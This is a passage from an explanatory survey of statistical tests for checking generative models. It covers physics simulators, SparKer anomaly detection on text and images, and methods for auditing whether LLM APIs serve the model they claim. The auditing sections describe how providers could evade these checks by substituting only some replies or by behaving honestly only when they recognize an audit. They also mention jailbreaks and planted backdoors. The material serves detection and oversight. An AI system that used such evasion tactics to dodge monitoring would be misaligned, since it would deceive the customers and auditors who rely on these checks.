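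These results don't contradict the good agreement that Vaselli and colleagues reported. A Z-score of 11.82 means that FlowSim certainly differs from the simulator, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference, and even a very small difference will produce a score that high with enough samples. Diefenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how large the remaining discrepancies are and where they occur, instead of only checking whether the model passes.

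### Finding the badly modelled regions

NPLM can help with the question of where, because the learned function $f$ has a value at every point. Cappelli and colleagues convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f(x)}}$$

A score near 0.5 means the two densities agree, a score near 1 means the generator produces too many points like the one scored, and a score near 0 means it produces too few. They demonstrated this on two of the four-dimensional Gaussian models by plotting the 1% of generated points with the highest scores against the reference. The plots showed that the model trained on 100,000 points poorly reproduced the tails of the distribution and the correlations there. For the model trained on 500,000 points, the high-scoring points were spread more evenly, because most of the high scores were due to chance.

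Every batch has a top 1%, even one from a perfect generator, so the scores need a baseline too. Cappelli and colleagues plotted them alongside scores from ten reference-only runs. Diefenbacher and colleagues also suggest checking the classifier itself by weighting each generated point by $e^{-f(x)}$. If the classifier has learned the right ratio, the weighted histograms should match the real ones. If they still differ, the evaluator shouldn't rely on the classifier to locate the faults. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because histograms of single variables can agree even when the correlations between variables are wrong.

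An individual jet may be physically unremarkable and still score high, only because the generator produces too many jets like it.

### How far to trust the p-values and the reference

Cappelli and colleagues calibrated each FlowSim test with 200 reference-only samples. By counting alone, 200 samples can't give a p-value smaller than 1/201 (a Z-score of about 2.6). To get Z-scores such as 11.82 (a p-value of around $10^{-32}$), they fitted a chi-squared distribution to the 200 results and read the p-value from its tail.

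The fit looks good wherever they checked it, but they say they don't clearly understand why. In theory, the statistic of an ordinary likelihood-ratio test follows a chi-squared distribution when the samples are large. Amram and colleagues note that this result does not generally hold for NPLM, and treat the fit mainly as a diagnostic tool. Badaracco and colleagues derived a chi-squared limit for a similar test, but only with fixed kernels and no penalty on their weights, and NPLM as applied to FlowSim uses a penalty. Two hundred samples also provide very little information about the distribution so far out in the tail. We can safely conclude that FlowSim fails with 200,000 jets, but we should be less confident in the exact score.

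A stronger penalty tends to improve the agreement with a chi-squared distribution, but according to Amram and colleagues, it may also make the test worse at detecting sharp, localized faults. An evaluator who tunes the test for clean p-values may therefore reduce its statistical power.

The procedure also relies on the simulator being accurate. FlowSim was tested against a simplified simulator that used programmed random errors in place of a detailed detector simulation, so the results show how well FlowSim copies a toy detector. Even full simulators are not accurate enough for some kinds of collision, particularly those dominated by the strong nuclear force. A generator trained on such a simulator can reproduce the simulator's mistakes and still pass, while one that was closer to nature would fail.

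Physicists can partly allow for this if they know how the simulator might be wrong. They describe each uncertainty by an adjustable parameter $\nu$ and let the reference vary with it:

$$t=2\log\frac{\max_{w,\nu}\mathcal{L}(H_{w,\nu})}{\max_{\nu}\mathcal{L}(R_{\nu})}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the likelihood of the data, $R_\nu$ is the adjusted reference, and $H_{w,\nu}$ is that reference multiplied by $e^{f}$, where $w$ denotes the kernel weights. The test then counts only differences that no allowed adjustment of the simulator can explain, so it can no longer detect a generator fault that looks like one of those adjustments.

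## Finding a few generated items hidden in a large sample

Some generators produce sound output except for a small share of faulty items, which can look much like the rest. Grosso and colleagues designed SparKer, a two-sample test, for this case. It is based on the same likelihood ratio that Cappelli and colleagues use to validate physics generators, but it has a handful of movable kernels instead of many fixed ones. An earlier paper, *Learning dictionaries of New Physics with sparse local kernels*, argued that a model with few kernels suits anomalies that disturb the normal distribution only mildly.

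If 50 of 1,000 generated items are faulty and the fault raises one feature by one standard deviation, the sample average of that feature moves by 0.05 standard deviations, which is only 1.6 standard errors. But if half of the faulty items fall in a small region where the reference would put 5 items in 1,000, the region will contain about 30, too many for chance to be a plausible explanation. A test that finds this region can detect the fault even if each item in it looks normal on its own. Finding it is difficult because a space with hundreds of dimensions has a vast number of small regions, and some of them will look overfull by chance in any sample.

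### Kernels that compete

SparKer models the logarithm of the ratio between the density of the sample and that of the reference as

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}a_i\,p_i(x)\,k_i(x),\qquad k_i(x)=e^{-\|x-\mu_i\|^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad p_i(x)=\frac{k_i(x)}{\sum_j k_j(x)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of kernels, $\mu_i$ is the centre of kernel $i$, and $\sigma$ is their shared width. The amplitude $a_i$ is positive if the kernel marks an excess of sample items and negative if it marks a shortage. Training moves the centres and changes the amplitudes to maximize the likelihood-ratio statistic. A cap and a penalty keep the amplitudes from growing too large, because the statistic could otherwise increase without limit around a single item with no reference items nearby.

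The factor $p_i$ makes the kernels compete. At a point where one kernel has a value of 0.8 and another 0.2, their shares are also 0.8 and 0.2. With equal amplitudes, they contribute to $f$ in a ratio of 16 to 1 (0.64 to 0.04), compared with 4 to 1 without the shares. Moving a kernel to a region that another kernel already covers therefore brings little benefit. Grosso and colleagues placed two anomalies at −5 and −10 on a line and trained a model with two kernels. Without competition, both kernels moved to −10, where the anomaly stood out more. With competition, one kernel moved to each anomaly.

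The main statistical reason to use few kernels is that each additional one can fit more of the chance clusters in normal data. This raises the statistic on reference-only samples, so a real fault has to produce a higher value to stand out. Suppose, for simplicity, that the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per adjustable number, and that a fault adds 15 to it on average. At a 5% false positive rate, the test detects the fault about 87% of the time with 5 adjustable numbers, but about 40% with 50.

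The researchers found a similar pattern in simulated collisions that produce pairs of muons, each described by five variables. They added a few collisions involving a hypothetical new particle, or a smooth excess with no peak, and measured the power at a 5% false positive rate:

| Added collisions | 2 kernels | 5 kernels | 50 kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New particle, 200 GeV | 38% | 33% | 12% |
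| New particle, 300 GeV | 70% | 47% | 21% |
| New particle, 600 GeV | 70% | 32% | 13% |
| Smooth excess | 71% | 35% | 23% |

Using more than two kernels can increase power. In a one-dimensional test with the anomaly far out in the tail, power was 62% with two kernels and 86% with five. The researchers used five in all their text and image experiments. Five may not have been the best number for every experiment, but fixing it in advance avoids the bias of trying several numbers and reporting the most favourable result.

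The number of kernels also gives only a rough idea of the model's flexibility. In the 384-dimensional space used for text, each kernel has 384 coordinates and an amplitude, so five kernels have 1,925 adjustable numbers, more than the 1,000 weights in a model with 1,000 fixed kernels. SparKer therefore still needs calibration on reference-only samples to show how much it can fit by chance.

### Shrinking the widths

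A kernel responds only to items within a few widths of its centre. If the centre is at −3 and an anomaly is at −10, a kernel of width 5 has a value of about 0.38 at the anomaly, while one of width 0.05 has a value of $e^{-9800}$, so the anomaly has almost no effect on the narrower kernel. In an experiment with an anomaly at −10 and normal data centred on −3 and 3, a kernel with a fixed width of 1 moved to the anomaly. Wider kernels did not locate it precisely, and very narrow ones hardly moved.

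The right width depends on the anomaly, which the evaluator doesn't know. SparKer starts with kernels twice as wide as the 99th percentile of the distances between items, then narrows them in equal steps to half the 1st percentile. The kernels can explore the whole space while they are wide and settle on particular regions as they shrink. This also provides a test at each width along the way, and the researchers combine several of these into one p-value:

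1. Train the kernels on the sample and record the statistic at several widths.
2. Repeat the training on many samples that contain only reference items.
3. At each width, turn the statistic into a p-value by ranking it among the reference-only results for that width.
4. Combine the p-values with a rule based on the smallest one and the product of them all.
5. Apply the same rule to the reference-only samples, and rank the combined result among theirs.

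The last step corrects for running several tests. If an evaluator ran five independent tests and reported the smallest p-value without correction, it would be below 0.05 for 23% of faultless samples.

### Faults it finds and faults it misses

The revised version of the paper compares SparKer with many other tests on artificial data. The one-dimensional reference is an exponential distribution, which is densest near zero. Each sample has about 2,000 ordinary points and a small cluster of extra ones. Falkon, an implementation of the NPLM test, uses 1,000 fixed kernels here. The table gives each test's power at a 5% false positive rate, so a value near 5% means the test is no better than random flagging.

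| Test | Dense region (4.5% extra) | Tail (0.5% extra) | Far tail (0.25% extra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparKer, 5 kernels | 92% | 80% | 86% |
| Falkon | 84% | 59% | 67% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 9% | 55% | 82% |
| Typicality | 3% | 6% | 16% |

The distance test works well only where normal points are scarce. The maximum mean discrepancy detects the large cluster in the dense region but not the few points in the tails. The typicality test, which Nalisnick and colleagues developed for image models, checks only the average likelihood, which a few extra points barely change.

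SparKer is less suitable for a fault that alters many items slightly. The researchers took a reference made of four two-dimensional clusters and narrowed one cluster by 10%. SparKer detected the change 37% of the time, compared with 90% for Falkon and 91% for the maximum mean discrepancy. An image generator whose pictures are all a little too smooth might have this kind of fault. Someone who doesn't know what fault to expect could run both SparKer and a test with many kernels, as long as the calibration accounts for running two tests.

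Detecting that a sample contains anomalies is also easier than picking them out. For the cluster in the dense region, SparKer's score for individual points had a recall of 22% at a 5% false positive rate, even though the test rejected 92% of the samples. The four standard outlier detectors in the comparison had a recall of zero. Even the best possible score would find only a little over half of the anomalies at that false positive rate, because normal points outnumber them even at the centre of the cluster.

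### Imitation lines of Dante

To test detection on generated text, Grosso and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, for random stanzas from Dante's *Divine Comedy*. Some of the lines it returned were imitations. The researchers removed exact duplicates, which would have been easy to detect, and mixed the generated lines with real ones in samples of 1,000 lines, 2% to 20% of them generated. Sentence-BERT, a network that represents the meaning of a sentence, turned each line into 384 numbers. The reference data were real lines from the poem.

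SparKer had nearly full power when 5% of the lines were generated, so it almost always rejected a sample with 50 imitations among 950 real lines. In the first version of the paper, this was five times the power of Falkon and the maximum mean discrepancy. In the revised version, which compares the methods more broadly across all the applications, Falkon also remains sensitive. The evidence therefore seems stronger for using a likelihood-ratio test on this kind of data than for using SparKer in particular.

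SparKer's advantage is clearer in what an evaluator can learn after a rejection. As with NPLM, the function $f$ gives every item an anomaly score between 0 and 1, but SparKer's $f$ is a sum of only five terms, $f_i(x)=a_i\,p_i(x)\,k_i(x)$, each of which is large only near one place. An evaluator can group the highest-scoring items by the kernel that contributes most to their scores, then read each group to see what its members have in common.

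Two groups of lines stood out in the Dante sample. One kernel responded to lines that began "Poca sapienza e" ("little wisdom is"), a construction that never occurs in the poem. Another responded to lines that began "E come quei che" ("and like those who"), an opening Dante does use, but which Llama repeated many times with invented continuations. A reader would have no reason to suspect any one of these later lines, because only their number is abnormal. This resembles the goblins in ChatGPT's answers, except that the test found the phrases without anyone guessing which words to count.

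Sorting by kernel works well here because the fault was a verbal habit that anyone can recognize from a few lines. If the items near a kernel shared a property that readers don't notice, sorting would produce a list with no obvious explanation. The researchers also plotted the lines by the strength of the two most active kernels, and the generated lines separated clearly from the real ones. The two groups overlapped in a plot of the directions with the most variance. The clear separation in the kernel plot is partly to be expected, because SparKer had placed those kernels specifically to separate this sample from the reference.

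The sampling settings may have made the stock openings more common. Llama sampled each token from the smallest set of likely candidates whose combined probability reached 10%, which often leaves very few options. Settings that discourage repetition partly offset this, but the stock openings remained. Lines generated from a wider choice of tokens might be more varied and so harder to detect.

### Striped textures among photographs

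Grosso and colleagues also tested SparKer on the striped surfaces that uncertainty scores had missed in Li and colleagues' experiments. They compared samples of 1,000 images, a few of them striped, with a reference set of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The ResNet50 classifier turned each image into 1,000 numbers, one for each ImageNet category.

When 20 of the 1,000 images were striped, SparKer's p-value was at most 0.003. In the revised version's comparison, SparKer was at least as powerful as every other test on these images. Uncertainty scores are computed from the same 1,000 numbers, which contain the information needed to detect the stripes, but a measure of the classifier's confidence discards most of it.

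This helps with the problem Li and colleagues raised, but it doesn't replace a detector that checks one image at a time, because SparKer needs a batch in which several anomalies resemble each other. The kernels would have little to detect if the batch held a single striped image among 1,000 photographs, or ten foreign images of ten unrelated kinds.

The paper's first version also reports that SparKer's score, at a threshold of 0.95, picked out the striped images with 92.5% recall and a 1.1% false positive rate. If 20 of 1,000 images were striped, that would mean 18 or 19 correct flags and about 11 wrong ones. That would be a very good result for individual images, but the figures may be too favourable. Scores tend to be biased on the data used to fit the kernels, so the researchers later added a procedure for artificial data that fits the kernels on one half of the data and scores the other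 half.

That version's comparison with earlier detectors is weaker still. SparKer's false positive rate was 2.5% at 95% recall, which the paper contrasts with 66% from Li and colleagues. But the 66% is the share of foreign images that a confidence score missed at a 5% false positive rate. The two numbers measure different kinds of error on different data, so they can't be compared directly.

The individual kernels were again informative. The ImageNet photographs that SparKer wrongly flagged also contained stripes, so the kernels had found a visual property rather than the boundary between the two collections. ResNet50 labelled the centres of two kernels "zebra", and the most anomalous images were spread over categories that included tigers, velvet and dishrags. An evaluator could conclude that the sample has too many striped things, but whether any of them is a problem would depend on what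 the images are for.

### Real photographs against a generator's copies

The most direct check of a generator compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-5m, a large collection of images that a diffusion model generated to imitate CIFAR-10. Grosso and colleagues used 100,000 generated images as the reference and the 10,000 real images from the CIFAR-10 test set as the sample. ResNet50 again supplied the 1,000 features. SparKer rejected the hypothesis that the real images followed the generator's distribution, with a p-value of at most 0.005, or 2.6 standard deviations.

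The p-value is only an upper limit because the researchers calculate it by counting calibration runs, and 200 runs can't give a value below 1/201, or about 0.005. The striped-texture test had 300 calibration runs, so its lowest possible p-value was about 0.003. The difference between the two p-values therefore doesn't show which discrepancy is larger.

More calibration runs would lower the limit, but each training run in the CIFAR experiment took over nine hours on a graphics processor, so 200 runs would take one processor about 78 days. Reaching the five standard deviations that physicists require for a discovery would take about 3.5 million runs. Cappelli and colleagues avoided this by fitting a chi-squared curve to their calibration results, but this assumes the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data. For text, a run took less than five minutes, so thousands of runs would be practical.

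A rejection also has several possible explanations. The generator may fail to produce some kinds of image, or the two collections may have been resized, compressed or rounded differently. Calibration can't distinguish between these explanations, because the calibration runs compared generated images only with other generated images. A useful control would be to process real and generated images the same way and see whether the difference remains. Another would be to test real CIFAR-10 training images against real test images, since the diffusion model learned from the training images and the sample came from the test images.

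The generator appears to produce too few images of certain kinds. Three of the kernels marked regions with more real images than expected under the generator's distribution, and ResNet50 labelled their centres "rule" (a ruler), "Pekinese" and "crossword puzzle". The "Pekinese" label could indicate a shortage of small, fluffy dogs. The other two are harder to interpret, because CIFAR-10 has no rulers or crossword puzzles and ResNet50 has to assign every image to one of its fixed categories. Those labels may reflect straight edges or grid-like patterns, but checking this would require looking at the images near each centre.

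Because the generator's output was the reference, the highest-scoring items are real photographs of kinds that the generator rarely or never produces. They could help a developer decide what the next version should produce more of. Finding faulty generated images would require swapping the two collections, so that the generated images are scored against the real photographs.

As with FlowSim, the rejection doesn't measure how much the difference matters. To get a better idea, an evaluator could estimate what share of real images the generator neglects, then check whether a model trained on generated images does worse on the neglected ones.

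### Dependence on the embedding

SparKer can find an anomaly only if the embedding puts the anomalous items close together, in a region where the reference has relatively few items. Sentence-BERT evidently did this for lines with the same opening. It may not do so for lines with the wrong number of syllables, because it was trained to capture meaning, not metre. SparKer also treats a sample as an unordered collection of lines. Shuffling the real lines of the *Divine Comedy* would destroy its rhyme scheme and story but leave the set of embeddings unchanged, so the test would find nothing wrong.

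Grosso and colleagues leave open what makes an embedding good for detecting anomalies. They conjecture that a good one should make it easy to trace an anomaly back to some attribute of the original item, as it was with the openings of the lines. The number of dimensions seems to matter less. In a test with simulated particle jets, SparKer's power stayed about the same as they varied that number. This may not hold for other data, because they had trained the embedding specifically to distinguish types of jet.

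The researchers hope that methods like SparKer will eventually help align large models, or make them behave as intended. Their experiments do not test this, because they only added known anomalies to normal data or compared two known collections, and the only language model they used was imitating a poet. Detecting deceptive or harmful answers would require a large set of trusted answers to similar requests and an embedding in which the bad answers form a cluster. The method might detect the problem if a model gave the same kind of bad answer in 5% of cases, but if the model misbehaved differently each time, its bad answers would not form a cluster that a kernel could detect.

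## Checking which language model an API is serving

Many developers use a language model through an API, an interface that sends prompts to a company's servers and returns the replies. They can't see which model wrote them. Running a large model is expensive, so a provider may compress it or quietly replace it with a smaller one. The provider may also fine-tune the model (train it further), watermark its output, or change the hidden instructions that precede each prompt. Some of these changes are well meant, but an unannounced change can still break a customer's software or stop a researcher from reproducing a result.

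Benchmark accuracy often doesn't reveal that an API is serving a compressed model. Compression is usually done by quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran four benchmarks on five models before and after compressing them to 8 bits. Llama-3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, fell from 78.2% to 77.8% on general knowledge and from 88.4% to 87.5% on school mathematics. Its score on difficult science questions rose from 29.6% to 33.2%.

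Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. The models usually named their model family, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or compression got a correct answer, and a hidden instruction could often make a model give a false name. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers on 10,000 replies from each version of a model. Given a single reply, the classifiers guessed the version correctly about half the time, no better than chance.

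### Comparing completions position by position

A single reply may give almost no evidence of which model produced it, but an auditor can collect many. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore treats the problem as a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, to the API and to a trusted copy of the model. The null hypothesis is that both produce the same distribution of completions for each prompt.

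Their test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function $k$ that measures how similar two completions are:

$$\text{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are independent completions from the trusted copy, and $z$ and $z'$ are independent completions from the API. If the two sources have the same distribution, completions from different sources are on average as similar as completions from the same source, and the terms cancel. (Some texts call this quantity the squared MMD.)

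The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two completions have the same token:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

$L$ is the maximum length, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the tokens match and 0 otherwise. The test compares only completions of the same prompt.

Suppose the trusted copy completes a prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the API completes it with "the dog sat" and "a dog sat". The two trusted completions match in two positions, and so do the two API completions. The four pairs of one trusted completion and one API completion have 2, 1, 1 and 0 matches, an average of 1. The estimated MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

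To find out whether 2 is unusually large, the auditor can use a permutation test. If both sources have the same distribution, the labels "trusted" and "API" are arbitrary, so the auditor shuffles them and recomputes the MMD. Four completions can be split into two pairs in only three ways. The original grouping gives 2, and each of the other two gives −1 (an estimate can be negative even though the true MMD can't). Only one of the three groupings gives a value as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 1/3, the lowest possible with so few completions. Ten completions from each source allow 92,378 groupings, so in practice the auditor tries a random selection of them.

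With this kernel, the MMD depends only on how often each token appears in each position, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. If one model answers "the cat sat" or "a dog ran" equally often, and another answers "the cat ran" or "a dog sat" equally often, both use each word equally often in each position. The MMD is therefore zero, although the models never give the same answer. A kernel that counts only identical completions would detect this difference, but it needs far more data because long completions are rarely identical, even when they come from the same model.

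### The first audit of commercial endpoints

Gao and colleagues tested the method on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts per test, each the beginning of a Wikipedia passage in one of five languages, and completions of up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 completions per prompt from each source, the test's median power was 77.4% at a 5% false positive rate. Power varied a great deal with the model and the alteration:

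| Model | Watermark | 4-bit compression | 8-bit compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |

The test was weak at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision, but this matters little to most customers because 16-bit precision is commonly accepted. The test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It almost always detected a changed temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token.

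In summer 2024, the researchers audited 31 endpoints (each a single model offered by a single provider) from nine companies, covering four Llama models. An endpoint passed if its output was consistent with Meta's released weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. The researchers repeated each test on ten samples at a 1% false positive rate, and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the repeats rejected the null hypothesis. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

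The audit flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, including all four from Perplexity. The output of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from the released model's about as much as the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Other cases were closer. The paper gives two lists of flagged endpoints, each with a total of 11, but one includes Amazon's Llama-3 70B and the other includes Replicate's instead.

A pass is weaker evidence than a flag, because the test can miss a compressed model. APIs return text rather than tokens, so the audit had to compare completions character by character, which lowers the test's power. When the researchers ran their own compressed models through the same procedure, it always caught 4-bit compression. It caught 8-bit compression at least 92% of the time in the two 70B models, but 12% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B and never in Llama-3 8B. Together AI passed every test, although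 it disclosed that it used quantization. (The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.) In a simpler test on Llama-3 8B, increasing the sample from 250 to 1,250 completions raised the power to detect 8-bit compression from 30% to 96%.

### Partial substitution and false alarms

Cai and colleagues object that a dishonest provider could easily evade this test by substituting only some of the completions. They mixed completions from the original and 8-bit versions of the 70B models. When 20% came from the 8-bit version, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false positive rate. With smaller models, power stayed below 20% even when every completion came from the 8-bit version.

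Mixing works so well because the MMD is a squared distance. If a share $\pi$ of replies comes from a substitute, the average features of the API's output move only that share of the way towards the substitute's, and the MMD falls to $\pi^2$ times its value under full substitution. At 20%, that is 1/25, so the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many completions to detect the substitution. But the provider gives up most of its savings, unless it can recognize an audit and behave honestly only then.

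The other problem is false alarms caused by inference software, the programs that run a model. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is processing at once. A tiny difference can change one token, and every later token depends on that one. Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and sent 100 prompts to several APIs and to their own copies of the same models. No API gave the same replies as the matching copy on all 100 prompts.

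Differences in prompt formatting can also cause a false alarm, because the auditor is then comparing replies to different prompts. The standard software for Llama-3.1 inserted the current date into each prompt, but the APIs that Gao and colleagues audited did not. The researchers noticed this because the token counts differed, and they removed the date from their own prompts.

Cai and colleagues conclude that the test can't be fully trusted, and note that the MMD can be large even for a reputable provider such as Together AI. But all the endpoints from Together, Azure and Deepinfra passed the 2024 audit, so differences in software don't always make an endpoint fail. These differences become more of a problem as tests become more sensitive, for the same reason that the particle generator FlowSim failed once the batch was large enough.

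### Cheaper and more sensitive methods

Later methods get more information from each request, often by requiring more access or by asking a narrower question.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing (2024) | Text from the API and a reference | Under $1 per audit | 11 of 31 endpoints flagged |
| Log-probability tracking (December 2025) | Token log-probabilities from the API | $0.14 a year, hourly checks | 37 suspected changes, 189 endpoints |
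| DiFR (2025) | The weights, and a shared random seed or temperature 0 | One pass of the model over each reply | 4-bit compression detected within 300 tokens |
| B3IT (February 2026) | Text from the API at its lowest temperature | $2.20 a year, hourly checks | 8 of 53 endpoints changed in 23 days |
| Relay audit (October 2026) | Text from the API and a trusted endpoint | $0.003–0.048 per audit | Separates 16 models from one another |

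**Log-probability tracking.** Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens with each reply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the prompt "x" and request one token. They average each token's log-probability over an earlier and a later period, and use the average absolute difference between the two as the test statistic. A permutation test shows whether the difference is larger than normal fluctuation.

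One study compared methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. Log-probability tracking had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for model equality testing. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks would cost $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with model equality testing. Many of the alterations were very small, such as a single step of fine-tuning, so the 0.670 doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that model equality testing has high power to detect 4-bit compression.

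The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They could not confirm these, so they set a strict threshold, flagging a change only when the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. Two of the providers they asked about earlier suspected changes declined to give details, and two did not reply. The main limitation is access to log-probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned.

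**Near-tied prompts.** Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, got nearly the same sensitivity from text alone. Their method, B3IT, uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. If the first token's logit (the model's raw score for it) exceeds the second's by $d$, and no other token is close, then at temperature $T$ the model picks the first with probability

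$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

With an exact tie, $p$ is 50% at any temperature. Suppose a small change to the model raises $d$ from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, $p$ rises only to about 50.2%, which would take hundreds of thousands of samples to detect reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the model almost never gives the other answer. A prompt without a near tie wouldn't reveal the change at this temperature, because the model would give the same answer before and after it.

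Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but many arise in practice from rounding and from the fluctuations described above, which also cause false alarms in other tests. An auditor can find ties by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer. The researchers found at least one such prompt for more than three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints.

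With five prompts and three samples of each, B3IT detected slightly altered models with an AUROC of 0.90, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The closest text-only competitor, a temperature-0 version of model equality testing, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. In a 23-day trial, 8 of 53 commercial endpoints showed a lasting change. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

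In these trials, both methods compared an endpoint's output with its own earlier output, so a provider that served the wrong model from the first day would pass every check.

**Matching the random seed.** Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, check replies against the model's actual weights. Much inference software picks each token by adding a random number to every logit and choosing the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed and has the weights can work out which token the provider should have picked. The score for a token $t$ is

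$$\delta(t)=\max_i(\ell_i+T g_i)-(\ell_t+T g_t)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $g_i$ is its random number. The score is zero if the provider picked the expected token. If the expected token has a total of 5.30 and the provider's token has 5.28, rounding could easily explain the difference of 0.02. If the provider's token has 3.10, rounding is a poor explanation. With honest inference, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

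Averaging the score over 300 tokens was enough to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly, even at false positive rates below 1%. Detecting milder compression, applied only to the model's stored record of the conversation, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The test is also hard to evade. A provider can pass a simpler check of average log-probability by adjusting the compressed model's temperature, but the individual tokens still don't match the seed.

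The method requires open weights and a provider that lets customers set the seed. At temperature 0 the auditor needs no seed, but a provider could serve the genuine model only at that setting. Software differences can still cause deviations when the seed is shared. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a popular software library running the correct weights produced deviations about as large as those from the mild compression. Karvonen and colleagues left that library out of their main reference set. Including it would have made the mild compression look normal, but excluding it means that a provider who uses the library honestly may fail the check.

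*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for relays, which are services that resell access to other companies' models. The auditor asks the relay to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have persistent preferences in such choices, so the frequency of each answer serves as a fingerprint. The auditor sends each of five prompts 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted endpoint.

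A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each of the five prompts, and the next step combines them so that one very small p-value can dominate. If one prompt has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.0005. This is useful if a relay recognizes some of the prompts and sends only those to the model it claims to serve.

The researchers tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 current models with another. For the four models they examined in detail, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, averaged over honest and substituted endpoints. Every substitute was a different model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can detect a compressed copy of the original model. The researchers also proposed a way to estimate what share of requests a relay diverts to a substitute. When they simulated this with stored answers instead of testing a real relay, the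 estimate was typically off by about 3 percentage points with 200 answers per prompt and half of the requests diverted.

False alarms are again the main weakness. The researchers kept the model the same and changed only its settings or hidden instructions. The audit flagged DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time when the model was told, for example, to answer directly or in lower case. It flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 less often after minor changes, but still in up to 31% of cases. A flag could therefore mean that the relay is serving a different model, or only that it has added an instruction of its own.

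Some recent processors can run a program in a sealed area and issue a signed record of exactly which code and weights they used, which gives providers a stronger way to prove their honesty. Cai and colleagues found that running a model this way reduced the output of a busy server by less than 3%. However, the provider has to volunteer, and customers have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

### Different, but not necessarily worse

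A rejected null hypothesis means only that the outputs differ. Gao and colleagues also measured how often each version of Llama-3.1 8B solved 20 programming problems, averaged over many attempts:

| Source of Llama-3.1 8B | Audit result | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | Passed | 72% |
| Fireworks | Flagged | 68% |
| Released weights, 32-bit | Reference | 67% |
| Together AI | Passed | 66% |
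| Deepinfra | Passed | 64% |
| Amazon | Flagged | 52% |
| Released weights, 16-bit | Reference | 39% |
| Groq | Flagged | 26% |
| Perplexity | Flagged | 6% |

The four flagged endpoints range from slightly better than the 32-bit reference to almost useless. The two versions that the audit accepted as genuine are also 28 points apart, a surprisingly large gap for a change in precision, so neither a flag nor a pass indicates a particular level of quality. The size of the MMD is more informative than the verdict alone. Across pairs of sources, it explained about 39% of the variation in the size of the accuracy gap, but it doesn't show which source was better.

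Some detectable differences have no effect on quality. For example, log-probability tracking found one case in which the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. Conversely, an MMD test may miss a difference that does affect quality, such as when a relay sends a fifth of its requests to a much worse model.

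A sensitive test can show that a model has changed without showing whether it has become safer. It would flag a model retrained to resist a newly discovered jailbreak, a prompt that gets around its safeguards, and it might also flag a model in which an attacker had planted a backdoor. xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered hidden instructions on three occasions in 2025, two of which were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A monitor could have raised an alarm each time, but someone would still have had to read the replies to find out what was wrong. None of these methods measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. That requires a test of that specific behaviour that tolerates changes too small to matter.

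## Auditing a fine-tuned model for a change in behaviour

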